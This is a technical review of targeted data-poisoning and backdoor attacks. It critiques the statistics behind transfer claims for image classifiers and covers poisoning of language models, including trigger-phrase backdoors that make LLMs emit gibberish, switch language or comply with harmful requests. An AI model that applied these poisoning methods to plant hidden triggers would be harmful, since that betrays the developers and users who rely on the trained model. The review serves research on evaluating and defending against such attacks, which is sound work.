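$$\tau=\max\left\{\frac{\langle\theta_p,\ g_c(\theta_p)\rangle}{\kappa},\,0\right\}.$$

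In this formula, $g_c(\theta_p)$ is the average gradient of the clean data at $\theta_p$, and $\kappa$ is a constant that depends only on the number of classes. The bound applies to reaching those exact weights. Other weights might also misclassify the target and need fewer poisons, so $\tau$ is better for ranking targets than for showing that an attack is impossible. The paper's class averages are all below 0.4%, well within the 1% budget.

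For each class of target, the researchers compared the label hardest to induce with the easiest. Distance and the budget bound each ranked the two labels correctly for eight of the ten classes. Distance misranked them for cats and horses, and the budget bound misranked them for dogs and horses. The averages for the two labels were close, however. For airplanes, the average distance was 0.119 for the hardest label and 0.105 for the easiest, with standard deviations of 0.042 and 0.030. Within groups of images with similar EPA, both measures separated easy attacks from hard ones better than EPA did.

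### Where the variation comes from

The appendices of *MetaPoison* had already shown that success depends on the target. Huang and colleagues used poisoned frog images to attack 20 airplane images and found highly variable success rates. They report training 20 victim models per airplane in the text but 12 in the caption. They also tried all 100 combinations of poison class and target class, using a tenth of the training data, a poison budget of 10%, five targets per combination and two victim models per target. The attack could succeed with every combination, although trucks were the hardest targets and frogs the easiest. They concluded that the particular image matters more than the pair of classes.

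The seed used to design the poisons mattered much less, since the six sets, each tested on 300 victims, gave almost identical results. Testing on those 1,800 victims gives a very precise measure of the attack on one bird but no information about other birds.

The victim's seed matters more when the poison budget is small. In the experiment with 72 victims at each budget, the attack nearly always succeeded at 5%, but at 0.5% the outcome varied from one network to the next. A researcher who trained only one victim at 0.5% could have reported either success or failure.

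### When eighty victims count as ten

Geiping and colleagues typically drew ten targets at random and trained eight victims for each. That makes 80 victims, but not 80 independent trials. Suppose that half of all targets always succumb and the other half never do. The first victim for a target then settles the result for the other seven, and the experiment amounts to ten coin tosses. The standard error of the average success rate is

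$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{10}}\approx0.16,$$

or 16 percentage points. Treating the 80 victims as independent would give $\sqrt{0.25/80}\approx0.056$, or about 6 points. A measured rate of 50% would have a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 81%, whereas the mistaken calculation would give 39% to 61%.

Most experiments fall somewhere between these extremes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out the statistics for tests of language models, where several answers to one question play the part of several victims for one target. With $n$ targets, $K$ victims per target and $x$ as a target's own success rate, the variance of the average is

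$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right).$$

Extra victims shrink only the second term. Applied to three imaginary populations of targets, each with an average success rate of 50%, the formula gives these standard errors in percentage points:

| Design | Every target always or never succumbs | Targets' rates spread evenly from 0% to 100% | Every target has a 50% rate |
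|---|---|---|---|
| 10 targets, 8 victims each | 15.8 | 10.2 | 5.6 |
| 10 targets, 80 victims each | 15.8 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| 80 targets, 1 victim each | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

If the targets differ, using ten times as many victims barely improves the estimate of the success rate, while spreading the original 80 victims over 80 targets improves it a great deal. However, the researcher must then design 80 sets of poisons, which would take about 480 hours on a graphics processor with *MetaPoison*. This partly explains why early experiments used so few targets.

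Geiping and colleagues correctly calculated their standard errors from the ten averages for individual targets. For the attack without augmentation, which succeeded in 32.5% of trials, they report a standard error of 12.3 points, while 80 independent trials would have given 5.2. For the ensemble of eight surrogates, which succeeded in 78.75%, the corresponding errors are 11.8 and 4.6 points. In both cases, the 80 victims gave only as much precision as 12 to 15 independent trials. Huang and colleagues gave no such errors for their 60 victims per class pair, but the standard error on their 72% for ResNet20 should lie between 6 points, if all targets were equally hard, and 14, if the attack always succeeded on some targets and always failed on the others.

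Ten targets are also too few for the usual formulas to be reliable. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small tests with known success rates and found that the standard intervals contained the true rate less often than they should, even when the calculation allowed for groups of related questions. The intervals fail completely when every trial succeeds, because they shrink to zero width. Geiping and colleagues report one such result, from ten targets, as 100% with a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, one of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for independent trials, runs from 72% to 100% for ten successes out of ten.

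### Average, worst case and the attacker's choice

Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should report success on the hardest targets, because security guarantees concern the worst case and an average overstates what attacks can do. Success on the hardest targets is a good measure of an attack's power, but if the attacker can choose the target, the defender's worst case is the easiest one. Of the 900 attacks on airplanes, 528 succeeded every time. They accept that attackers could use their measures to find easy targets, but point out that attackers could already do so by trying many attacks. They also suggest that defenders protect the easiest targets first.

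How much choice an attacker has depends on their purpose. Geiping and colleagues imagine someone who wants a luggage scanner to pass one particular bag. If that bag is a hard one, the success rate on easy bags is irrelevant. An attacker who would accept any misclassified bag has a much easier task. The average success rate describes a third situation, in which the target is chosen at random. The 78.94% figure is a fair estimate for a random airplane and a random label, and it misleads only when readers take it as the chance of success against a target that someone has chosen.

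### What a fair test of transfer must report

A reader needs several facts to interpret a success rate for poisons made on surrogates:

- how the researchers chose the targets, how many they used, and the success rate for each one, not just the average;
- how often clean networks already give each target the attacker's label;
- the number of victims per target, with a standard error that treats the target as the unit;
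- what the surrogates and victims had in common, including architecture, training images, augmentation and training settings;
- the perturbation bound, and the budget as a number of images, a share of the dataset and a share of the class;
- the number of surrogates, their seeds and stages of training, and the total computation.

Comparisons between attacks should test both on the same targets and analyse the difference on each target. Miller recommends this for comparing language models because it removes the variation they share. Geiping and colleagues reused their ten targets across experiments but published a separate error for each attack. If the results are treated as independent, those errors imply a standard error of 13 points on the difference between the augmented single surrogate and the ensemble of eight. If the two attacks' results had a correlation of 0.5 across targets, the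 standard error would be about 10 points.

Even then, finding out how many surrogates an attacker needs would take larger experiments than anyone has run on the common benchmark, which has 100 targets. Suppose the true success rate is 45% with one surrogate and 55% with four, as the benchmark scores for gradient matching suggest. With one victim per target, researchers would need about 390 targets for each attack to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing both attacks on the same targets would reduce this to about 195 if the correlation between their results were 0.5.

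## How far poisons carry when the victim is built differently

In most of the experiments so far, the victim had the same architecture as the surrogate and differed mainly in its seed. An attacker who cannot see the victim often won't know its architecture or training settings. *MetaPoison* reports in its abstract that its poisons transfer to victims with unknown settings and architectures. But results on the common benchmark suggest that ordinary changes to the victim can ruin an attack.

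### Changed training settings

Huang and colleagues made poisons on surrogates that all used a step size of 0.1, batches of 125 images, and no augmentation or other regularisation (measures that discourage overfitting). They designed poisoned dog images for ten target birds at a budget of 1% and trained 30 victims per target, varying the step size, batch size and regularisation. Augmentation and large changes to the step size or batch size lowered the success rate, but not substantially. The result for augmentation surprised the researchers, because random crops and flips change an image far more than the poisoning does.

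Gradient matching is more sensitive and usually failed when only the victim used augmentation. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, also tested the reverse case, in which only the surrogate used augmentation. Their target was a particular car rather than a single photograph. The attacker had ten photographs of the car from different angles, and the researchers measured success on the remaining photographs, about 90 per car. They tested the usual form of gradient matching, which compares only the gradients' directions, and a new form that also compares their size. The surrogate and the victim were both ResNet-18s, with a budget of 1% and a perturbation bound of 16.

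| Attack uses augmentation | Victim uses augmentation | Direction only | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 82% | 90% |
| yes | no | 12% | 34% |
| no | yes | 39% | 63% |
| no | no | 39% | 79% |

Both forms of the attack worked least well when the attacker used augmentation and the victim did not. Differentiable augmentation therefore suits poisons to victims that augment their images, as most developers do, rather than making them more effective in general. An attacker who uses it in place of an ensemble relies on a guess about the victim's settings.

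*MetaPoison*'s poisons may have transferred better because they were made to work on many networks at once, but no experiment has tested both attacks on the same victims while changing one setting at a time.

### From one architecture to another

Huang and colleagues also made poisons on each of three architectures (their small six-layer network, ResNet20 and VGG13) and tested them on the other two. ResNets have shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer, while VGG networks are plain stacks of layers. Poisons made on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other architectures. Poisons made on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20 than poisons made on ResNet20 did on VGG13.

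The researchers guess that the cause is their VGG13's lack of batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's outputs according to their average and spread over each batch. They suggest that batch normalisation might keep poisons from fitting one network too closely. They do not report the obvious test, which would be to make poisons on VGG13 with and without batch normalisation.

They also suggest that an attacker could design poisons on the strongest architecture available, here ResNet20. Later results do not support this as a general rule. Souri and colleagues treated VGG11 as the weaker network when they tested their backdoor attack, Sleeper Agent. Poisons made on VGG11 succeeded on 57% of patched images when the victim was a ResNet-18, while those made on a ResNet-18 succeeded on 32% when the victim was a VGG11. Chen and colleagues chose VGG11 as their surrogate because its poisons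 transferred better. The attacks and networks differ too much to show why the later results disagree with the earlier suggestion, but a network's accuracy evidently does not reliably predict how well its poisons transfer.

### More seeds or more architectures

Geiping and colleagues entered gradient matching in the common benchmark using three sets of surrogates. Chen and colleagues later entered their version, which also matches the gradients' size, using two sets.

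| Attack | Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction only | one ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Direction only | four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Direction only | two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |
| Direction and size | one ResNet-18 | 52% | 42% | 20% |
| Direction and size | four ResNet-18s | 61% | 57% | 19% |

Using four ResNet-18s instead of one made no difference on VGG11 with either form of the attack. The mixed ensemble raised success on VGG11 from 7% to 35%. With 100 trials for each rate, the standard error of the increase is between 5 and 6 percentage points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

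Geiping and colleagues conclude that a mixed ensemble easily overcomes the problem of transfer, but their ensemble contained two VGG11s, so VGG11 was no longer an unknown architecture. The row shows that one set of poisons can work on three architectures the attacker has prepared for, with little or no loss of effectiveness on the two besides VGG11, but not whether they would work on a fourth. The researchers also do not report a test with VGG11 surrogates alone, which might have done as well on VGG11 as the mixture did.

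Extra seeds sometimes helped on another architecture. In the second attack, using four ResNet-18s raised success on MobileNet-V2 from 42% to 57%, a difference of about two standard errors. The direction-only attack gained only one point on MobileNet-V2, so the benefit may depend on the objective.

The choice of objective can matter more than the number of seeds. Chen and colleagues tried matching gradients only by the distance between them, which depends on size as well as direction. Poisons made this way with one ResNet-18 succeeded on 30% of VGG11 victims, a higher rate than four ResNet-18s achieved with either of the other objectives. The same poisons succeeded on only 19% of ResNet-18s and 7% of MobileNet-V2s, so changing the objective mostly moved the successes from one architecture to another.

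### Leaving the victim's architecture out

Souri and colleagues compared ensembles that included the victim's architecture with ensembles that excluded it, which the benchmark did not do. The rates below are the shares of patched images that the victim classified under the attacker's label, with a poisoning budget of 1% and a perturbation bound of 16.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
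|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18, retrained four times | not in this test | 29% | 32% |
| Four, from MobileNet-V2 and ResNet-34 | 70% | not in this test | 46% |
| Four, from the two architectures other than the victim's | 63% | 42% | 55% |
| Six, including the victim's architecture | 68% | 67% | 85% |

The third row is the best evidence that a mixed ensemble helps against an architecture the attacker has not prepared for. On VGG11, the ensemble of ResNet-18s and MobileNet-V2s reached 55%, compared with 32% for the single ResNet-18. The second row, with 70%, is a less demanding test because ResNet-34 is a deeper version of ResNet-18.

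The comparison is flawed because the researchers retrained the single surrogate on the poisons as they designed them, but not the ensembles. This may have given the single surrogate an advantage, since retraining helped when the victim had the surrogate's architecture, but it may also have tied the poisons more closely to that architecture. In the benchmark tests of Chen and colleagues, retraining a single ResNet-18 lowered success on all three architectures, including from 20% to 6% on VGG11 and from 52% to 38% on ResNet-18. They could not explain this, since retraining had helped in their tests with cars. The mixed ensemble's benefit could therefore be larger or smaller than the table suggests.

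Including the victim's architecture in the ensemble added another 30 points on VGG11 and 25 on MobileNet-V2, but only 5 on ResNet-18. Part of the gain may come from using six surrogates instead of four. Zhu and colleagues' ensembles had earlier shown a similar limit with GoogLeNet.

### Two trials on a commercial service

A commercial service is a harder test because the attacker knows neither the architecture nor the training procedure. In 2020 both research groups tested their poisons on Google's Cloud AutoML, which trained an image classifier on whatever dataset a customer uploaded.

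Huang and colleagues made dog poisons on ResNet20, added them to CIFAR-10, and uploaded the dataset to the service, which trained 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. With a budget of 0.5%, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. More than 15% of 20 models means at least four successes. Even if all 20 trials were independent, four successes would give a 95% interval of about 8% to 42%.

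Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned copy of ImageNet for a single target, with poisons made on ResNet-18. In all five runs, the attacker's label was among the model's five most likely labels for the target. It ranked first in only one run, the only one that meets the usual definition of success. The attack also had generous limits, with a perturbation bound of 32, four times the bound in their main ImageNet result, and a budget of 0.1%, about the size of a whole class.

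These trials show that poisons can work on a system whose design the attacker does not know, but they are too small to establish how often this happens. Neither group compared a single surrogate with an ensemble, or one architecture with a mixture.

### An explanation from gradients

Demontis and colleagues proposed a general account of why attacks transfer. In the simplest case, an attacker makes a small change of length ε to an input, in the direction that most increases a surrogate's loss $\hat\ell$. If the victim's loss $\ell$ is roughly linear over so small a change, it rises by

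$$\Delta\ell\approx\varepsilon\,S\,R,\qquad S=\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert,\qquad R=\frac{\langle\nabla\hat\ell,\nabla\ell\rangle}{\lVert\nabla\hat\ell\rVert\,\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert}.$$

$S$ measures how sensitive the victim is and does not depend on the surrogate. $R$ is the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's. If $S=5$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $R=0.6$, the victim's loss rises by 0.3, compared with 0.5 if the attacker had used the victim itself as the surrogate.

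The same formula applies to poisoning if $\ell$ is the loss after training and the gradient measures how that loss responds to changes in a poison. The cosine $R$ compares how two networks respond to changes in the same image, whereas the cosine in gradient matching compares the gradients that two sets of images produce in one network's weights.

A third quantity, $V$, measures how much the surrogate's loss at a given point varies when the surrogate trains on different samples of data. If the loss varies a lot, the attacker may find a change that works only for that surrogate.

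The researchers tested the account on attacks that lower a classifier's overall accuracy. In one experiment, simple classifiers learned to tell handwritten eights from nines using 500 images, and the attacker added up to 125 poisons. The poisons transferred better when $R$ was higher. The best surrogates were mostly about as complex as the victim, meaning they could fit their training data about as closely. For evasion attacks, simple surrogates did best because their losses varied less. In a second poisoning experiment, on photographs of faces, simple and complex surrogates did not differ clearly. The researchers did not use neural networks as surrogates for poisoning, because designing such poisons on them was still an unsolved problem.

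It is therefore unclear how well the account by Demontis and colleagues fits deep networks trained from scratch. Cinà and colleagues summarise it as showing that a surrogate should match the victim's complexity. That advice is hard to apply here because the account provides no complexity ranking between a ResNet and a VGG network. Demontis and colleagues vary complexity through settings such as the strength of regularisation, and they warn that it is comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm.

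Alignment is more useful, because it can explain why extra seeds and extra architectures have different effects. The following calculation uses invented numbers. Suppose that the gradients of any two networks have a cosine similarity of 0.5 if they share an architecture and 0.1 if they do not. If all the gradients have the same length and the attacker follows their average, the similarity between that average and a new victim's gradient is:

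| Surrogates | New ResNet | New VGG |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Four ResNets | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Two ResNets, two MobileNets | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Two ResNets, two MobileNets, two VGGs | 0.41 | 0.41 |

For example, the similarity for four ResNets and a new VGG is $4\times0.1/\sqrt{4+12\times0.5}\approx0.13$. As in the earlier variance calculation, averaging cannot remove what the surrogates have in common. The benchmark results for gradient matching are similar, in that three extra ResNet-18s helped against ResNet-18 but not against VGG11, and adding VGG11 made a large difference. In the calculation, a mixture without the victim's architecture gains little, but Sleeper Agent gained 23 points on VGG11 with such a mixture. Either the real architectures have more in common than these numbers assume, or retraining had held the single surrogate back.

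The account explains the difference between the two directions of transfer less well. $R$ is the same whichever network is the surrogate, so the difference must come from $S$, the victim's sensitivity, or from something the formula leaves out. In Sleeper Agent's tests, poisons made on the victim's own architecture succeeded 85% of the time against ResNet-18 and 75% of the time against VGG11, so ResNet-18 was slightly easier to poison. That difference is in the right direction but seems too small to explain the gap between 57% and 32%.

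The guess about batch normalisation would fit an explanation based on $V$ if normalisation makes the surrogate's loss more stable. But Demontis and colleagues found that stability mattered less than alignment for poisoning, and that more variation even helped for one kind of surrogate. None of the papers on attacking deep networks report $S$, $R$ or $V$ between their surrogates and victims, so these explanations remain untested.

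### Vision transformers

The early tests used convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbouring patches. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, whose attention layers can relate distant parts of an image directly. Chen and colleagues tested whether poisons made on VGG11 work on networks with such layers. The attacks again targeted cars photographed from many angles, with a budget of 1% and a bound of 16.

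| Victim | Direction only | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 61% | 80% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 41% | 74% |
| LeViT-384, which includes attention layers | 51% | 61% |

On Swin V2, a larger and more modern transformer, the attack succeeded 41% of the time. Poisons from a convolutional surrogate can therefore work on transformers, though less often than on other convolutional networks. An objective that matched both direction and size made up for much of what the attacker didn't know about the victim. With it, success on ResNet-18 was only 10 points lower than when the surrogate was itself a ResNet-18. All these results came from one surrogate architecture, and the researchers did not test an ensemble that included a transformer.

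Such ensembles exist for evasion attacks. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), the basic attack used four convolutional surrogates. It succeeded at least 99% of the time on those networks and 32% to 68% of the time on four transformer-based networks. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) reports that replacing some convolutional surrogates with transformers raised success on transformers and made little difference on convolutional networks. Poisoning showed the same pattern with VGG11, but an evasion attack targets a model that is already trained, so the size of the gain may not carry over to poisoning.

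Other recent papers report high transfer, but under conditions that are easier for the attacker. The backdoor attack in *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) typically succeeds more than 90% of the time on transformers, even in black-box tests, but the attacker also adds a trigger to the test image. In *Osmosis Distillation* (2026), the victim fine-tunes an existing model mainly on a small synthetic dataset supplied by the attacker, which teaches the model a hidden second task. The results were almost the same on DenseNet-121 as on ResNet-18, the surrogate's architecture, but this attacker controls far more of the training than one who alters 1% of the images.

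### Infusion: estimating the effect of a poison

Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, return to the exact formula that earlier researchers had found too expensive for deep networks. Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one of its training examples changed. Let $f$ be the probability that the model gives the target the attacker's label, and let $H$ be the table of second derivatives of the training loss. In the notation of the two-level problem, altering image $i$ by $\Delta_i$ changes $f$ by about

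$$-\frac{1}{N}\,(\nabla_\theta f)^{\top}H^{-1}\big[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\,\ell_i\big]\Delta_i .$$

The bracket, multiplied by $\Delta_i$, is the change in the image's training gradient. Multiplying this change by $-H^{-1}/N$ gives the shift in the final weights, and multiplying that shift by $\nabla_\theta f$ gives the change in probability. In a model with one weight, 100 training images and $H=2$, an alteration that raises an image's gradient by 4 shifts the weight by $-4/(100\times2)=-0.02$. If $f$ rises by 0.5 for each unit the weight falls, the alteration adds 0.01 to the probability.

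To avoid inverting $H$ exactly, the researchers use an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers separately and breaks each layer's part of $H$ into smaller pieces. The attack then has four steps:

1. Train a small ResNet on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs.
2. Use the influence estimates to pick the 100 images (0.2%) that most hold back the attacker's label.
3. Alter those images over 50 steps in the direction that should raise $f$ most.
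4. Go back to the weights saved after epoch 9 and repeat the last epoch with the altered images.

The experiment paired 200 test images with each of the ten classes, for 2,000 trials. The probability the model assigned to the chosen class rose in every trial, by 23 percentage points on average. The share of trials in which the model ranked that class first rose from 10% to 37%.

The starting figure is 10% because a model gives each image one label, so one of the ten classes was already its first choice before the attack. In the 1,800 trials where the target class was not already the first choice, the attack succeeded 547 times, or 30%. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Infusion did better than replacing one influential image with a mislabelled copy of the target, but generally worse than inserting 100 such copies.

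To test transfer, Rosser and colleagues made poisons on a ResNet and on a simple convolutional network, then tried each set on both. They used three images for each of the 100 pairs of true and chosen class. Poisons worked consistently on the architecture they were made on. Across architectures the effect was weak and uneven, with some pairs of classes transferring far better than others. Transfer was generally stronger from the simple network to the ResNet than in the other direction. The probability of the chosen class often rose by 0.2 to 0.5, but these figures are the best result for each pair of classes, so the rise for a typical image was smaller. The researchers do not report how often transferred attacks changed the model's first choice. They also trained the two networks with different optimisers and step sizes, so the test does not separate the effect of architecture from that of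 training settings.

The method worked less well on text. On small transformers trained to encrypt words with a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, it made the attacker's chosen shift more likely but rarely changed the answer when the model was confident. It worked best where the model already gave the wrong answer some probability. These poisons were changes to the model's internal representation of the text, which a real attacker could not make. On a language model with 8 million weights trained on children's stories, the researchers changed about 19 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each of 100 stories to try to make the model write one animal's name in place of another's. The chosen animal's probability rose more than other animals' did, but it overtook the original animal's in only about 0.1% of places.

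In all the main image experiments, the victim started from a network trained on clean data for nine of its ten epochs, and the poisons were added only for the last. This is closer to fine-tuning than to training from scratch, and a much easier test for the attack than those *MetaPoison* and gradient matching passed. The effect generally shrank when the researchers started the retraining earlier, up to a full run of ten epochs from random weights. They attribute this to the model having more time to recover, and say there is no good evidence that such attacks would survive a full training run.

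## Whether surrogates matter for poisoning language models

Luo, Wang and colleagues note in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) that Infusion changed behaviour reliably only in vision models. Researchers disagree about whether an attacker needs surrogates at all to poison a language model. Some have shown that optimised poisons carry over from one language model to another. Others have found that plain examples of the unwanted behaviour, which an attacker can write without a surrogate, work on models of very different sizes.

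In the image experiments, attackers needed surrogates partly because the clean-label rule kept them from adding the target image with the wrong label. In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn by predicting each next token in a large collection of documents. These documents have no labels for a person to check, so an attacker who can add documents can include direct examples of the behaviour they want the model to learn.

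### An ensemble of seeds and stopping points

*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) adapted *MetaPoison*'s approach to text. The attack aims to make a model misjudge any text containing a chosen phrase, such as the title of a James Bond film, without including that phrase in any of the poisons. The method simulates one training step and averages the gradient over a staggered ensemble of clean models with different seeds. Words can't be changed slightly, as pixels can, so the method replaces one token at a time and uses the gradient to estimate which replacement would help the attack most.

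They compared these poisons with plain ones that did contain the phrase:

| Task | Victim | Plain poisons | Optimised poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging reviews as positive or negative | fine-tuned | 100% success with 50 | 49% with 50 |
| Writing negative text about a product | fine-tuned | began to work at 50 | nearly 20% of outputs negative with 150 |
| Mistranslating "iced coffee" as "hot coffee" | trained from scratch | 100% with more than 30 | over 40% with 150 |

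The training sets had about 50,000 to 160,000 examples. In the translation test, the researchers relaxed their rule and let the word "coffee" appear in the poisons.

Where the figures allow a comparison, the plain poisons were more effective. Optimising the poisons helped the attacker hide them, since a developer who noticed the problem could not find them by searching for the phrase. The researchers describe all three victim models as trained from scratch, but two started from pretrained weights, so the evidence about unknown weights is narrower than it first appears.

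Wallace and colleagues do not report in their main text how well a single surrogate would have worked. No later study of language models appears to have used an ensemble of seeds and checkpoints, so the disputed question of whether many surrogates work better than one is essentially untested on text.

### Secret sequences from a single surrogate

The most thorough test of optimised poisons in pretraining uses one surrogate and has a harmless purpose. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) consider a publisher who suspects that a developer will train a language model on their dataset without permission. The publisher invents a secret prompt and a secret response, both random strings of tokens, and adds poisons that should make any model trained on the dataset associate the two, even though neither appears in the training data. If the developer's model later completes the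 prompt with the secret response, the publisher has evidence that it was trained on the dataset.

The idea came from work on images. In *Data Taggants* (2024), Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi used gradient matching to alter images in a dataset so that models trained on it would give chosen labels to randomly generated patterns. The dataset's owner could check a model for this behavior using only its predictions.

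*Winter Soldier* applies the same objective to text. Let $P_\theta$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to a piece of text, $x_s$ the secret prompt, $y_s$ the secret response and $z$ a poison. The method looks for the $z$ that maximises

$$\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta\big[-\log P_\theta(y_s\mid x_s)\big],\ \nabla_\theta\big[-\log P_\theta(z)\big]\Big).$$

The first gradient is what training on the secret itself would produce, and the second is what training on the poison produces. As with images, the surrogate's weights stay fixed while the program improves the poisons.

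The program must change the text gradually to follow the gradient, so it gives each position in the poison a share of every token in the vocabulary instead of a single token. A position might be 70% "cat", 20% "dog" and 10% "tree". A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it, so it can also process the weighted average of the three lists. The program adjusts the shares to raise the cosine, with some randomness that keeps each blend close to a single token. At the end, it draws one real token for each position.

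The researchers used models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights. Each surrogate had pretrained on at least 20 billion tokens of clean text. The victims started from new random weights and trained on 5 billion tokens of poisoned text for the two smaller sizes and 10 billion for the largest. Each surrogate had therefore trained on at least twice as many tokens as its victim. The attack still worked, which supports Geiping and colleagues' view that a single well-trained surrogate can be enough.

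For the 360-million-weight model, poisons made up 0.003% of the training tokens, and the publisher's test gave a p-value as low as $10^{-14}$. The p-value is the probability that a model not trained on the dataset would do at least as well on the secrets. For the 1.4-billion-weight model, the p-value was about $10^{-55}$ with less than 0.005% of tokens poisoned. The poisons did not noticeably change the models' scores on ordinary benchmarks.

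Bouaziz and colleagues also tried putting the secret prompt and response directly into the training data. This taught the secret most effectively, just as plain poisons had worked best for Wallace and colleagues. Bouaziz and colleagues argue for optimised poisons because a developer can stop a model from repeating passages of its training data, which would hide a secret it had learned word for word.

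### What the p-values measure

The test counts how many tokens of the secret responses are among the model's $\ell$ likeliest next tokens. The publisher drew those tokens at random from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, so a model that never saw the data has a chance of $q=\ell/V$ of including each one. With $n$ secret tokens, the chance of at least $t$ hits is

$$\sum_{j=t}^{n}\binom{n}{j}q^{\,j}(1-q)^{n-j}.$$

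Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, and the publisher has four secrets, each with a one-token response. A response counts as a hit if it is among the model's ten likeliest tokens, so an innocent model has a 1% chance of each hit. The chance of two or more hits is

$$6\times0.01^2\times0.99^2+4\times0.01^3\times0.99+0.01^4\approx0.0006.$$

Two hits out of four would therefore be strong evidence against the developer, although the poisons had failed to teach half of the secrets.

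The real vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, which makes accidental hits much rarer. The p-value of $10^{-55}$ came from four secrets with five-token responses, or 20 tokens in all. The formula gives roughly that value when 17 of the 20 are among the model's 20 most likely tokens. That is an impressive result, but the exponent mostly reflects how unlikely each hit would be by chance. The p-value is not comparable with an attack success rate, which would require the model to rank the right token first.

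### Transfer between model sizes

The researchers also tested whether poisons made on a model of one size work on another, using four secrets with one-token responses. For the smallest victim, counting hits among the ten likeliest tokens, they report p-values that fall steeply as the surrogate grows. With so few secrets, the formula also gives the number of hits behind each p-value:

| Surrogate | p-value for the 135-million-weight victim | Hits |
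|---|---|---|
| 135 million weights | $8\times10^{-4}$ | 1 of 4 |
| 360 million weights | $2\times10^{-7}$ | 2 of 4 |
| 1.4 billion weights | $3\times10^{-11}$ | 3 of 4 |

Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that poisons made on larger models are more effective on smaller ones. The p-values are good evidence that poisons from all three surrogates affected the victim, but weak evidence that the largest surrogate was better, because that claim depends on the difference between one hit and three. If the two surrogates were equally good and produced four hits between them, the larger one would get at least three about 24% of the time.

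The surrogates may also have differed in how much training they had received. In the paper's general set-up, the smallest surrogate had trained on 100 billion tokens, the others on 20 billion, and the victim on 5 billion. The smallest surrogate could have done worst because its stage of training was furthest from the victim's. An ensemble of checkpoints would be a natural way to test this, but the researchers did not use any ensemble.

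All the models also had very similar architectures and the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. A different tokenizer would split the poisons into different pieces and could easily break the pattern the optimisation had found. The researchers say transfer between tokenizers is not guaranteed. Their result is therefore better evidence of transfer between seeds and sizes than between unrelated models.

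### Plain examples across model sizes

The strongest evidence that attackers can do without surrogates comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models usually train on more data, so the number of poisoned samples would have to grow with the model. Souly, Rando and colleagues reported that the number needed hardly grows with model size.

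They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They trained each of these eight configurations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each count, for 72 models in total. The poisoned documents were plain examples of a backdoor in which a trigger phrase makes the model produce gibberish.

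With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every size, although those documents were a very different share of each training set:

| Victim | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisons |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion weights | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion weights | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. By the end of training, the trigger raised it by more than 200 at all four model sizes. With 100 poisoned documents, no attack succeeded. One possible explanation they give for the similar results across sizes is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which would offset the dilution by clean data.

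Souly and colleagues found much the same with other behaviours. They resumed the pretraining of an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisons the model had been trained on, rather than their share of the data, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisons again mattered most.

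None of these attacks needed a surrogate. The same kind of document worked on models with different seeds and sizes because it demonstrated the behaviour explicitly, and any competent model can learn to imitate the text it is trained on. An attacker using such poisons gains little from predicting the victim's gradients.

The optimised poisons in *Winter Soldier* don't seem to have used fewer tokens than plain ones. They made up to 0.005% of 10 billion tokens, or up to 500,000 tokens, while the 250 plain documents used by Souly and colleagues contained about 420,000. These figures don't show which method is more efficient, because teaching a secret that never appears in the data is a different task from teaching a visible backdoor. But only the plain poisons have worked on a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

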